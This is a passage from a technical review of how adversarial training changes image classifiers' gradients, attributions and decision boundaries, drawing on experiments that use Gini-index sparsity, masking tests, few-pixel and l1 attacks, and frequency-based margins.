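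If l∞ training produces sparse gradients because it penalises their l1 norm, training against a different attack should produce a different gradient pattern. Gong and colleagues tested this with an EfficientNet, a compact convolutional network, on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. They compared l∞ attacks with attacks that limit the l2 size of the change within each image patch. For these results they used a single attack step instead of PGD. The attack budgets apply to pixel values rescaled to a standard deviation of 1.

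| Training | Budget | Gini index of the gradient | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 0.465 | 89.0% |
| l∞ attack | 0.01 | 0.567 | 90.5% |
| l∞ attack | 0.05 | 0.620 | 84.1% |
| l∞ attack | 0.10 | 0.655 | 78.9% |
| Patch attack | 0.10 | 0.501 | 86.8% |
| Patch attack | 0.50 | 0.492 | 87.6% |
| Patch attack | 1.00 | 0.527 | 83.8% |

l∞ training has a considerably larger effect here than in the frog-and-ship network. The standard network's gradients are as uneven as if 53% of the pixels mattered equally and the rest not at all, and this figure falls to about 34% at the largest l∞ budget. Accuracy also drops by ten percentage points at that budget, so part of the change could come from the classifier being worse. The result at the smallest budget is more convincing because the Gini index rises by 0.10 with no loss of accuracy.

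The patch attack raised the Gini index much less, as expected, because its penalty doesn't favor concentrating gradients within a patch. Shuffling the pixels of a gradient leaves its Gini index unchanged, so the index can't show whether the large entries form connected regions.

A third kind of attack combines both effects. It corresponds to an elastic net penalty, which is ε₁ times the gradient's l1 norm plus ε₂ times its squared l2 norm. Raising ε₁ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the Gini index by 0.03 to 0.06, depending on ε₂, while raising ε₂ had no consistent effect. The l1 part therefore seems to cause the sparsity, as the theory predicts.

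Gong and colleagues differentiate the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, which brings their measurements closer to the boundary normal. The gradient of this probability is proportional to the gradient of the correct class's score minus the probability-weighted average of all the classes' score gradients. When only two classes have non-negligible probability, the gradient points in the same direction as the normal of the boundary between them.

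Two of Gong and colleagues' observations fit the theory less well. Training against seven-step l∞ attacks gave less sparse maps than training against one-step attacks, so the Gini values in the table may be too high for PGD training. When they added the gradient norm directly to the training loss, the maps did not become structured at all. They attribute this to the difficulty of optimising such a loss, which is plausible given that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had trouble with gradient penalties in ReLU networks. Still, if the penalty were the whole explanation, at least some of the effect should appear without the attack.

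They also trained a network on images with random Gaussian noise. Its maps were cleaner than those from standard training but clearly worse than those from adversarial training. Training on perturbed images of any kind may therefore explain part of the visual improvement, but not all of it.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient describes what happens when a pixel changes slightly. An attribution instead divides the network's output among the pixels. One common method, integrated gradients, compares the image x with a baseline image u, such as a black one, and gives pixel i the amount

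(xᵢ − uᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the straight line from u to x

where F here is the output to explain. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(u). If two networks both assign a probability near 1 to the image and near 0 to the baseline, their attributions have the same sum, so one network's attributions can't all be ten times smaller than the other's.

The factor xᵢ − uᵢ causes a different problem, because it depends on the image and not on the network. For the image (0, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the two linear classifiers with weights (3, 0.1) and (2.12, 2.12) have attributions (0, 0.1) and (0, 2.12). In both cases only the second pixel has a nonzero attribution, although the first classifier depends mostly on the first pixel. On MNIST, where most pixels are black, attributions are therefore sparse for any network.

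Chalasani and colleagues dealt with this by reporting how much the average Gini index rose compared with standard training. They used convolutional networks for the three image datasets and logistic regression for two tabular datasets, Mushroom (deciding whether a mushroom is edible) and Spambase (detecting spam). For comparison, they trained models on clean data with an l1 penalty on the weights.

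| Dataset | l∞ budget | Gini gain, adversarial training | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, l1 penalty | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom | 0.1 | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

On images, adversarial training raised the Gini index about 4 to 15 times as much as the l1 penalty did. The accuracy losses don't match exactly, but when Chalasani and colleagues varied the budget and the strength of the penalty, adversarial training gave a clearly better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The most persuasive case is CIFAR-10, where adversarial training made attributions sparser than the l1 penalty did and reduced accuracy less, even with a budget only an eighth of the usual 8/255.

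Adversarial training and the weight penalty gave similar gains on the tabular data, where each input has a single weight for the penalty to act on. In a deep network, an input can influence the output through thousands of paths, so setting many weights to zero may still leave every pixel with some influence. Adversarial training acts on the combined effect of all the paths, which probably explains its advantage in deep networks.

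A second attribution method, DeepSHAP, compares the network's output with its output on reference inputs and traces the difference back through the network. Adversarial training gave similar gains with this method, 0.06 on MNIST and 0.08 on Fashion-MNIST, so the result doesn't depend on using integrated gradients.

The gains on images are small in absolute terms. Starting from equal attributions for every input, a rise of 0.06 is equivalent to setting about 47 of MNIST's 784 attributions to zero, and a rise of 0.081 to zeroing about 250 of CIFAR-10's 3,072. The experiments also don't include an l2-trained network for comparison, so they can't show whether the l∞ norm is responsible.

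### Robust versions of CLIP

CLIP is a widely used network that represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space. In *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026) compared it with FARE and TeCoA, two robust versions made by fine-tuning CLIP's image network on adversarial examples with perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 4/255.

Bok and colleagues used brain scans to make their attribution maps, which is unusual. For each network, they trained a decoder to predict the network's vector for an image from the brain activity of a person looking at it. They then masked small patches of the image and recorded how much the match between the predicted vector and the network's own vector worsened.

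Averaged over four people, the Gini index of the maps was 0.23 for the original CLIP, 0.25 and 0.27 for FARE at the smaller and larger budgets, and 0.24 and 0.25 for TeCoA. The differences mostly have the expected sign but are much smaller than the variation between images. With the more robust FARE network, the index for one person ranged from 0.05 to 0.61 across images.

Bok and colleagues also measured normalised entropy, which is 1 when attribution is spread evenly across a map and 0 when it all falls on one pixel. Every average was between 0.986 and 0.991, so all the networks produced very diffuse maps. But the masks were up to 65 pixels wide, and summing over such large patches would blur any sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. This makes the method a weak test of reliance on individual pixels.

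The robust networks seem to use somewhat different parts of the image, and not just a subset of the parts that the original uses. Bok and colleagues compared the top 1% of pixels in the original and robust networks' maps, and divided the number in both sets by the number in either. The average was between 0.03 and 0.09, and only about 0.23 to 0.31 even for the top 20% of pixels. If a robust network simply dropped the weaker pixels, its most important pixels should be the ones that were already most important in the original. Some of the disagreement may come from the separate decoders.

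### Whether networks rely on the pixels with large gradients

Sparse gradients are evidence of reliance on few pixels only if pixels with small gradients really are unimportant. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah and colleagues tested a closely related assumption, that pixels with larger gradients are more useful for the task:

1. Train a network, and rank the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's score.
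2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set all other pixels to zero.
3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy, and measure its accuracy on test images with the same kind of masking.
4. Subtract the accuracy for the bottom pixels from the accuracy for the top pixels.

A random ranking scores zero on average. Step 3 trains new networks because the original network was never trained on images with most of their pixels missing, and it might fail for that reason alone.

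Standard networks scored surprisingly badly. With fully connected networks, the score was positive on SVHN but mostly no better than random on Fashion-MNIST. With ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative when k was below 40%. In those cases, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful to a new network than those with the largest.

Adversarially trained networks had clearly positive scores on all four datasets, and larger training budgets raised the scores further. On SVHN, with 10% of the pixels kept, they scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than standard networks. The results on CIFAR-10 were the same when Shah and colleagues replaced pixels with random noise instead of zeros.

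Both l2 and l∞ training had this effect, but in the experiments by Lunk and colleagues only l∞ training made gradients sparser. Adversarial training therefore appears to make the gradients' ranking of pixels more meaningful with either norm, and to concentrate them on fewer pixels only when the attacks are l∞.

A higher Gini index doesn't always come with a higher masking score. Gong and colleagues ran the same masking test on their Imagenette networks and averaged the scores over nine values of k. The score was 1.8 percentage points for standard training and 3.0 for l∞ training with a budget of 0.01. It fell to 2.1 and 2.0 at the larger budgets, even as the Gini index kept rising. This contradicts the finding that larger budgets raise the score. The difference may be because the networks trained with larger budgets were much less accurate, or because Gong and colleagues ranked the pixels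 with one network design and retrained a different one.

The masking test also has weaknesses as a measure of which pixels a network relies on. It shows which pixels are useful to a new network, but the original network may have used others. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they assume both networks use the same pixels. They also note that the test fails when features are redundant. If every pixel carries the same information, the score is zero even for a network that uses only one of them.

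The shape of the mask can also reveal the image's class. If a robust network's largest gradients follow an object's outline, the remaining pixels form the object's shape, and a new network could recognise that shape regardless of the pixels' values. This would raise the scores of robust networks in particular.

Synthetic images avoid some of these problems because the important pixels are known in advance. Gong and colleagues used images in which only certain marked regions distinguish the ten classes. The gradient maps of a standard network highlighted 44% of the pixels in those regions and 10.2% of the pixels outside them. After l∞ training, the figures were 65% and 4.7%. The improvement did not come only from highlighting fewer pixels, since the share of relevant pixels highlighted also rose.

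Shah and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their images of a digit above or below an uninformative pattern. A standard network's gradients were large on both halves of the image, but setting the whole pattern to zero almost never changed the network's predictions. A decision can therefore depend on far fewer pixels than the number with large gradients.

### One image and the whole dataset

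Suppose a network has the gradient (1, 0) at one image and (0, 1) at another. Each gradient has a Hoyer sparsity of 1, so the average sparsity is also 1. But if we average the magnitudes first, we get (0.5, 0.5), which has a Hoyer sparsity of 0.

The image results of Lunk et al., Gong et al., and Chalasani et al. are all averages of the first kind. They support the claim that robust networks use fewer pixels per decision, but those networks could still use every pixel for at least some images in the dataset.

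On the images with digits and patterns, training against l2 attacks removed the gradient from the pattern, but the network still had to use both halves across the dataset, since the digit could appear in either. Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradients of standard networks covered the pattern because digits appeared in that position in other images. To check, they made a version of the dataset with the digit always at the top. Standard networks trained on this version had large gradients only on the top half. They used fewer pixels across the dataset because the data had changed, without any adversarial training.

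Objects also move around in photographs, so this effect might account for some of the sparsity in robust image classifiers, but probably not all of it. On the digit images, l2 training was enough to produce the effect, but on CIFAR-10 it didn't raise Hoyer sparsity, so whatever sparsity l∞ training adds there must have another cause.

Chalasani and colleagues measured how much a model relies on each input across a whole dataset by averaging the size of that input's attribution over all the test examples, and reported the results for the two tabular datasets. On Mushroom, which has 22 input features before encoding, several features that had a large influence on the standard model had essentially none on the adversarially trained one. On Spambase, which has 57 features, far fewer kept a noticeable influence after adversarial training. The adversarially trained models therefore used fewer inputs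 overall. But both are logistic regressions, which apply the same weights to every example, so an input that loses its weight loses its influence on every example. A convolutional network can depend on a pixel in one image but not in another. The certified boxes for LeNets suggested this, because their narrow sides followed the outline of each digit.

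## Checks from network weights and from attacks that change few pixels

Gradients and attributions describe a network one image at a time, whereas its weights are the same for every image. In a small network, the weights show directly which pixels each first-layer unit responds to. Larger networks can also be checked with attacks that completely change a few pixels, since these changes are much bigger than those a gradient describes.

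### A robust MNIST network built on single-pixel thresholds

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues inspected the weights of their robust MNIST network, which was small enough to examine by eye. Its first layer has 32 filters, each a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. They also inspected a standard network and a second robust one that they had trained the same way as the first from different random starting weights. Each robust network used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of those 3 had a single non-zero weight.

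A filter with a single weight α reads one pixel, x, at each position. After the bias and the ReLU, its output is

max(0, αx − β)

The output stays at zero until the pixel value x exceeds the threshold β/α. If x is more than ε below the threshold, no allowed perturbation of that pixel can affect the output.

This works well for MNIST because most pixels are close to black (0) or white (1). With ε = 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3 and lower a white one to at least 0.7. A filter with α = 1 and β = 0.3 therefore ignores every allowed change to a black pixel, but its output for a white pixel can still vary between 0.4 and 0.7. Subtracting a second filter with β = 0.7 removes that variation, so every value up to 0.3 gives an output of 0 and every value from 0.7 upwards gives 0.4. The three filters had different thresholds, so later layers could combine them in this way,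 but Mądry and colleagues don't report whether they do. The network's accuracy fell sharply when ε rose slightly above 0.3, as expected if it had learned thresholds just outside the range the attacker could reach.

These neurons line up with single input axes, like those in the ten-input network of Shah and colleagues. But the filters cover the whole image, so they don't reduce the number of pixels the network can use. The filters do make the network's gradient sparse at each image. A black pixel well below every threshold has a gradient of exactly zero, yet turning it white can change the filter outputs as much as any single-pixel change can.

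Mądry and colleagues also built the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training. PGD fooled this network on every test image, so the thresholds alone don't explain the robustness.

Training on photographs probably would not produce the same filters. Photographs contain pixels of every brightness, so wherever the threshold is, some pixels will be close enough for an attacker to push them across it, even with the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Thresholding would also discard shading, which matters little for recognizing a handwritten digit but a lot for telling a cat from a dog. The inspection covered only MNIST, so the single-weight filters are best treated as a special case.

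### Sparse weights in other layers

The second layer of the robust MNIST network also had relatively sparse weights, with a wider range of values than in the standard network. This is partly because only weights connected to the first layer's three active filters can have any effect.

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, also write that networks trained with Mądry and colleagues' method often have many layers with sparse weights, and that they saw the same trend in their own networks. They give no percentages, and their mathematical explanation covers only linear networks, where the effect of an l∞ attack depends on the l1 norm of the weights.

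Their main experiment indirectly indicates how sparse the weights are, by measuring how quickly a verifier can prove robustness, which takes less time when fewer weights are non-zero. They trained convolutional MNIST networks with ε = 0.1, first with adversarial training alone and then with additional steps to remove weights.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Images proved robust | Average solving time |
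|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 seconds |
| With an l1 penalty on the weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 seconds |
| With the penalty, and weights below 0.001 set to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 12 seconds |

The verifier had up to an hour per image for the first network, which was tested on 100 images, and up to two minutes per image for the others. The l1 penalty made verification more than a hundred times faster and lowered accuracy by only 0.17 percentage points, so adversarial training had probably left many weights that the network didn't need. Solving time is only a rough guide to the number of weights, because it also depends on how many ReLUs a perturbation can switch on or off.

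Sparse weights are weak evidence about whether decision boundaries align with individual pixels. The robust MNIST network has about as few first-layer weights as a working network could have, and those weights still carry information from the whole image.

### What alignment predicts for few-pixel attacks

A few-pixel attack may change only k pixels but can set them to any valid colour. If the boundary is flat, changing input feature i alone reaches it after a distance of

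F/|gᵢ|

where F is the score gap and gᵢ is that feature's entry in the gradient of F. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, built an attack on this formula. The required distance can be impossible in practice, because pixel values have a limited range. In one ImageNet network, they could fool almost 100% of images by changing 0.037% of the pixels on average if they ignored the range. Clipping the changed images to valid values reduced this to 13%.

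If every value can move by at most 1, changing k values lowers F by at most the sum of the k largest gradient entries. Let sₖ be the share of the gradient's l1 norm that those entries contribute. The l∞ distance to the boundary is F/‖g‖₁, so the attack can succeed only if

sₖ ≥ l∞ distance

Adversarial training can increase the distance on the right by shrinking the whole gradient relative to the score gap, which makes every kind of attack harder. It can also increase the share on the left by concentrating the gradient in fewer pixels, which makes few-pixel attacks easier.

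Suppose a CIFAR-10 network depends equally on all 1,024 pixels, counting the three colour values of a pixel together. If the l∞ distance to the decision boundary is 1/255, an attacker must change at least 5 pixels. If training raises the distance to 8/255 and the gradient stays evenly spread, the attacker must change at least 33. If training also concentrates the gradient so that 5 pixels contribute 3.2% of it, changing those 5 may still be enough.

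If l∞ training aligns decision boundaries with individual input features, it should therefore protect much less against few-pixel attacks than against l∞ attacks. Even a network that ignores most pixels can be vulnerable to few-pixel attacks, because the attacker can choose the pixels that matter.

### How many pixels an attack needs

Modas and colleagues tested robustness to sparse perturbations on CIFAR-10 with a standard ResNet-18 and an l∞-trained one. With l∞ training, the median share of pixels that SparseFool changed rose from 1.27% to 2.44% (about 13 to about 25 pixels), and clean accuracy fell from 92.7% to 82.2%. They concluded that l∞ training doesn't significantly improve this kind of robustness. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, adds that the training budget was 8/255 and that the attack still fooled the l∞-trained network on every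 image.

Modas infers that sparse and l∞ perturbations exploit different image features. This may be true, but concentrated gradients would produce the same result, a large gain in l∞ robustness and a small gain in few-pixel robustness, even if both attacks exploited the same features.

SparseFool changes more pixels than necessary. On 100 images, a much slower attack needed to change only 0.2% of the pixels, or about two, to fool the standard network. SparseFool ran more than twice as fast on the robust network, which Modas attributes to a flatter boundary. If the flatter boundary also brought SparseFool closer to the true minimum, the rise from 13 to 25 pixels understates how much l∞ training helped.

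A comparison with randomly chosen pixels would test reliance on few pixels more directly. Modas and colleagues made this comparison for four standard ImageNet networks. SparseFool fooled the networks on 100% of images, but changing the same number of values as it typically changed, chosen at random, fooled them on only 10% to 18%. If l∞ training makes networks depend on fewer pixels, this gap should be wider for robust networks, but they did not repeat the comparison on robust networks.

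*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives more recent figures for networks trained in different ways and tested against several strong attacks. The table below shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each network classified correctly under all three attacks in a standard set.

| Network and training | 5 pixels | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels | 30 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
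| PreAct ResNet-18, standard | 5.7% | 0.1% | – | – | – |
| PreAct ResNet-18, l∞ | 44.3% | 23.6% | 10.8% | 6.3% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-18, l2 | 59.7% | 31.3% | 13.2% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| PreAct ResNet-18, few-pixel attacks | 72.9% | 59.2% | 47.2% | 35.2% | 19.5% |

l∞ training clearly helps against five-pixel attacks, more than SparseFool's results might suggest. But the protection is almost gone at 30 pixels, which is less than 3% of the image. If the boundary were flat and the network depended equally on every pixel, completely changing 30 pixels would do no more damage than moving every pixel by 7.5/255. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy when every pixel could move by 8/255, so an evenly sensitive network with similar l∞ robustness should have done far better than 0.7%. Some pixels must therefore matter much more than others, at least when they change completely.

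The ImageNet results show even less protection from l∞ training:

| Network and training | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 17.6% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50, l∞ (first version) | 19.1% | 7.6% | 3.7% |
| ResNet-50, l∞ (second version) | 16.9% | 7.6% | 4.6% |
| XCiT-S12, l∞ | 46.1% | 28.4% | 14.7% |

The three ResNet-50s have the same architecture, and at 20 pixels the robust ones do about as well as the standard one. The percentages include images that the network misclassified before the attack. Robust networks usually make more of these errors, so the table somewhat understates how much l∞ training helps. Even so, the pattern is close to what we would expect from concentration.

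XCiT-S12, a transformer, withstood few-pixel attacks far better than the robust ResNet-50s. Without a standard XCiT-S12 for comparison, we cannot tell how much of this difference comes from the architecture. The difference is large enough that comparisons between architectures are weak evidence about the effect of training.

### Comparing l∞ and l2 training

The two-pixel argument predicts concentration under l∞ training but not under l2 training, so few-pixel attacks should be relatively more effective against l∞-trained networks. The results in the CIFAR-10 table match this prediction up to 15 pixels, but the two networks differ in more than their training norm. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* includes three other pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that are better matched, since each pair shares an architecture. The figures below combine the three standard attacks with the paper's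 own, with at most 20 pixels changed.

| Architecture | Still correct, l∞ training | Still correct, l2 training |
|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2.6% | 6.2% |

The l2-trained network did better in two pairs and nearly tied in the third. This mildly supports the prediction, but the gaps are small and could also reflect differences in clean accuracy.

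Which of the two ResNet-18s looks more robust depends on the attack. Under one gradient-based attack, the l∞-trained network classified 10.0% of images correctly and the l2-trained network 6.3%. Under an attack based on random search, the l2-trained network did better, with 10.9% against 9.2%. The two attacks differed even more on the network trained on few-pixel attacks, which classified 75.4% of images correctly under the same gradient-based attack but only 35.2% under random search. A single attack can therefore make a network look far more robust than it is. Gradient-based attacks are especially risky for this comparison because training may change how informative the gradient is.

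### Whether l1 attacks need large changes

An ℓ1 attack with budget B can make a few large changes or many small ones. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) measured how much less effective the attacks become when no single value may change by more than a cap c.

If the boundary is flat, the attack lowers F by B times the average gradient magnitude over the values it changes, weighted by how much each one changes. With B = 4 and no cap, the attack can put the whole budget into the four values with the largest gradients, if each can move by 1. With a cap of 32/255 it must change at least 32 values, and with a cap of 2/255 at least 510. The cap doesn't weaken the attack if those values all have equally large gradients, but weakens it a lot if the gradient is concentrated on a few. Attacks on an aligned network should therefore need a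 looser cap.

For each network and attack, Shirian and colleagues reported the tightest cap that preserved at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success rate. They set B to 4 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. The table gives the results for the APGD and SLIDE attacks.

| Dataset | Network and training | Cap for APGD | Cap for SLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, standard | 16/255 | 32/255 |
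| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10, standard | 8/255 | 32/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | PreAct ResNet-18, l1 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | PreAct ResNet-18, l1, l2 and l∞ together | 64/255 | 64/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | XCiT-S12, l∞ | no cap sufficed | 64/255 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, standard | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16, standard | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | XCiT-S12, l∞ | no cap sufficed | 4/255 |

The APGD column appears to support the alignment claim, but the SLIDE column doesn't show the same pattern. In the APGD column, the l∞-trained networks differ most from the standard ones, and the other robust networks fall in between. In the SLIDE column, all three robust networks have the same cap on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet the robust network has a tighter cap than the standard ones. SLIDE's capped and uncapped versions also enforce the limits differently, so its results don't isolate the effect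 of the cap.

The l1-trained network also needed a looser cap than the standard networks. Training against l1 attacks penalises the largest gradient entry, so it should have made the gradient more even and allowed a tighter cap.

The difference in success rates may explain this. On CIFAR-10, uncapped APGD fooled the standard networks on at least 96% of the images they had classified correctly. The budget was probably larger than necessary for many of those images, so the attack could use it less efficiently and still succeed. The success rates against the robust networks were only 9% to 29%, which suggests that the budget was larger than necessary for far fewer images. Robust networks could therefore need looser caps even if their gradients were no more concentrated.

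Imperfect attacks add more uncertainty. Against ViT-B/16, a standard transformer, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation within the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search must have missed many successful attacks. The search could have a similar problem on the robust transformers, and the study includes no standard XCiT-S12 for comparison.

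### How well gradients predict large changes

The predictions for few-pixel and l1 attacks all assume a flat boundary. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested this assumption by setting one more pixel to the extreme colour that was most harmful according to the gradient, then comparing the predicted and actual changes in F.

The predictions were poor. Their correlation with the actual changes was −0.09 for the standard CIFAR-10 network, 0.17 to 0.19 for five l∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks, and between −0.05 and 0.04 for four l∞-trained ImageNet networks. In the l∞-trained PreAct ResNet-18, the gradient predicted that changing a pixel in the top 0.1% would lower F by 0.461 on average, but F fell by 0.072. In one robust ImageNet ResNet-50, the gradient predicted that F would fall by 0.079, but it rose by 0.053.

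The formula F/|gᵢ| can therefore greatly underestimate how far the most sensitive pixels must move. It can also overestimate this distance, as with the black MNIST pixels whose gradient is zero until they cross a threshold. However, these measurements may exaggerate the problem because they come from images that had already withstood part of an attack, and gradients could be least reliable on such images.

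The sum of the separate effects of changing one pixel and restoring another predicted their joint effect well, with a correlation of 0.95 to 1.00. Much of the error therefore seems to come from how the network responds to a large change in a single pixel, and little from interactions between pixels.

The same measurements include a more direct indication of concentration. For each pixel, the paper used the gradient to predict how much the most harmful colour would lower F. It then measured the kurtosis of these predicted values, which is high when a few are far larger than the rest and doesn't depend on the gradient's overall size. Among the CIFAR-10 PreAct ResNet-18s, the kurtosis was 20 for standard training, 28 for l∞ training and 11 for l2 training. Among the ImageNet ResNet-50s, it was 55 for the standard network and 303 and 250 for the two l∞-trained ones.

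These comparisons hold the architecture fixed, and they agree with the two-pixel argument and with the gradient sparsity that Lunk and colleagues measured. The l∞-trained XCiT-S12s had a lower kurtosis (19 on CIFAR-10 and 128 on ImageNet) than the l∞-trained convolutional networks on both datasets. Concentrated gradients therefore probably do not explain why APGD needed unusually loose caps against the XCiTs.

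Kurtosis depends heavily on the most extreme values, and the gradient's predictions failed badly for those values on ImageNet. The few-pixel results show that small sets of pixels strongly influence robust networks, but these need not be the pixels with the largest gradients.

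## Alignment with directions other than single pixels

Measurements in pixel coordinates show only whether some pixels matter more than others. A boundary can also have a strong preferred direction that mixes many pixels. Several research groups describe adversarial training as turning the boundary towards directions of this kind that the data determine, such as the line from one class to another or the low spatial frequencies of an image.

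### Two classes with unequal noise

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) derives the boundary's direction for two equally common classes with means μ and −μ, each with covariance Σ. Fitting this model by maximum likelihood gives a linear classifier whose boundary has the normal Σ⁻¹μ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives large weights to directions with little noise, even if the class means differ only slightly there.

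An l2 attacker can exploit those directions, because a small step along one of them changes the score a lot. Ilyas and colleagues proved that robust training with a small l2 budget leaves the learned mean unchanged but replaces the covariance with

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

Here I is the identity matrix. The term 1/λ is zero without an attack and grows with the attack budget. As it grows, Σᵣ gets closer to a multiple of I and the normal gets closer to μ, so the boundary gets closer to perpendicular to the line between the class means.

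For example, let the means be (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with a noise variance of 1 in the first feature and 0.04 in the second.

| 1/λ | Learned variances | Ratio of the weights | Angle between the normal and the line between the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0.04 | 1 : 25 | 43° |
| 0.1 | 1.19, 0.19 | 1 : 6.4 | 36° |
| 1 | 2.62, 1.22 | 1 : 2.1 | 20° |

The boundary from standard training is nearly parallel to the first feature's axis. Adversarial training with l2 perturbations makes the boundary more diagonal, which in this case reduces its alignment with the input features.

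An l∞ attack, by contrast, does not turn the boundary on the same data. The most robust linear classifier weights each feature by its mean minus ε, divided by its variance. Both means are 1, so the weights stay in the ratio 1 : 25 for any ε below 1. If the noise is equal and the means are unequal, only the l∞ attack turns the boundary. Neither norm always increases alignment, because the result also depends on how the signal and the noise lie relative to the axes.

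### The direction of the nearest wrong class

In photographs, the boundary can face a different direction near each image, so a line between two class means is too simple. *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen, 2020) proposed a local version. For each image, the measure uses the vector to the nearest possible image of the closest wrong class. It is the cosine of the angle between this vector and the gradient of the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. That gradient is the boundary normal with its sign reversed, so a cosine of 1 means the boundary is perpendicular to the shortest path to the other class.

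They also proved why this direction should matter for l2 robustness. Take two images from different classes, and suppose the network is linear around both and each is the other's closest class. The sum of their distances to the boundary is then

distance between the images × cosine

The Spheres dataset has two classes on concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. The best boundary lies halfway between them, 0.15 from each. A standard network had an average cosine of 0.659, which predicts a distance of 0.099, matching the measured distance.

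For real images, the nearest member of another class is unknown, so Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues trained generative networks to produce it. They compared standard and PGD-trained networks on six datasets, including Squares (noisy pictures of a large or small square) and chest X-rays labelled for lung disease. They also trained networks with six or seven PGD budgets and correlated the average cosine with robustness, measured as the l∞ attack size that reduces accuracy to 50%.

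| Dataset | Average cosine, standard | Average cosine, PGD | Correlation with robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres | 0.659 | 0.851 | 0.818 |
| Squares | 0.026 | 0.222 | 0.883 |
| MNIST, 3s and 5s only | 0.171 | 0.345 | 0.861 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.016 | 0.081 | 0.280 |
| MNIST | 0.075 | 0.181 | 0.897 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.041 | 0.996 |

PGD training raised the cosine on every dataset, but the values on photographs are tiny. At a cosine of 0.041, only about 0.2% of the gradient's squared length lies along the proposed direction. Errors in the generated images probably lower the cosine. On a small version of Squares, where the true direction is known, the method used for CIFAR-10 produced vectors whose average cosine with that direction was only 0.661. But that error seems too small to explain a value as low as 0.041.

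The correlation of 0.996 between cosine and robustness on CIFAR-10 doesn't establish that one causes the other, because a larger training budget could raise both. To test for a causal effect, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues trained networks on clean images with a reward for a high cosine, and robustness improved on all six datasets. On MNIST, this raised the cosine to 0.592 and the 50% attack size from 0.171 to 0.325. But PGD training reached an attack size of 0.554 with a cosine of only 0.181, so it must improve robustness on MNIST mostly in some other way.

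A gradient can align with both the direction to the other class and individual pixels. In Squares, the two classes differ only in a frame that covers about a quarter of the image, so a gradient that pointed exactly towards the other class would be zero outside the frame. In Spheres, the direction to the other class is the radius, which generally involves all 500 inputs, so the higher cosine there can't come from the boundary aligning with individual inputs.

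### Distances along spatial frequencies

The discrete cosine transform provides another set of directions. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across an image, and high frequencies describe differences between neighbouring pixels. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took blocks of frequencies from low to high and searched for the smallest l2 change within each block that altered the network's decision. They call the size of this change the margin, and it is large when the network barely responds to those frequencies.

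In standard networks on MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. On CIFAR-10 they were more even across frequencies, which suggests that the network used information from the whole spectrum. After l2 adversarial training, margins grew at all frequencies on all three datasets, but most at high frequencies.

This is surprising because the attacks during CIFAR-10 training changed mostly low frequencies. Also, the standard ImageNet network's high-frequency margin was already much larger than the training perturbations, so there was no obvious reason for training to increase it.

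Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain the increase with a synthetic dataset. A small gap separated the two classes along one direction, and the classes alternated in widely spaced clusters along another. When the points were less than 0.2 from the middle of the gap, the network relied almost entirely on the alternating pattern. When they were more than 0.5 away, it used the gap and ignored the pattern. Moving the training points slightly along one direction therefore changed the boundary along a perpendicular one. Adversarial training might remove high-frequency features from a network in the same way, though the synthetic example can't establish that it does.

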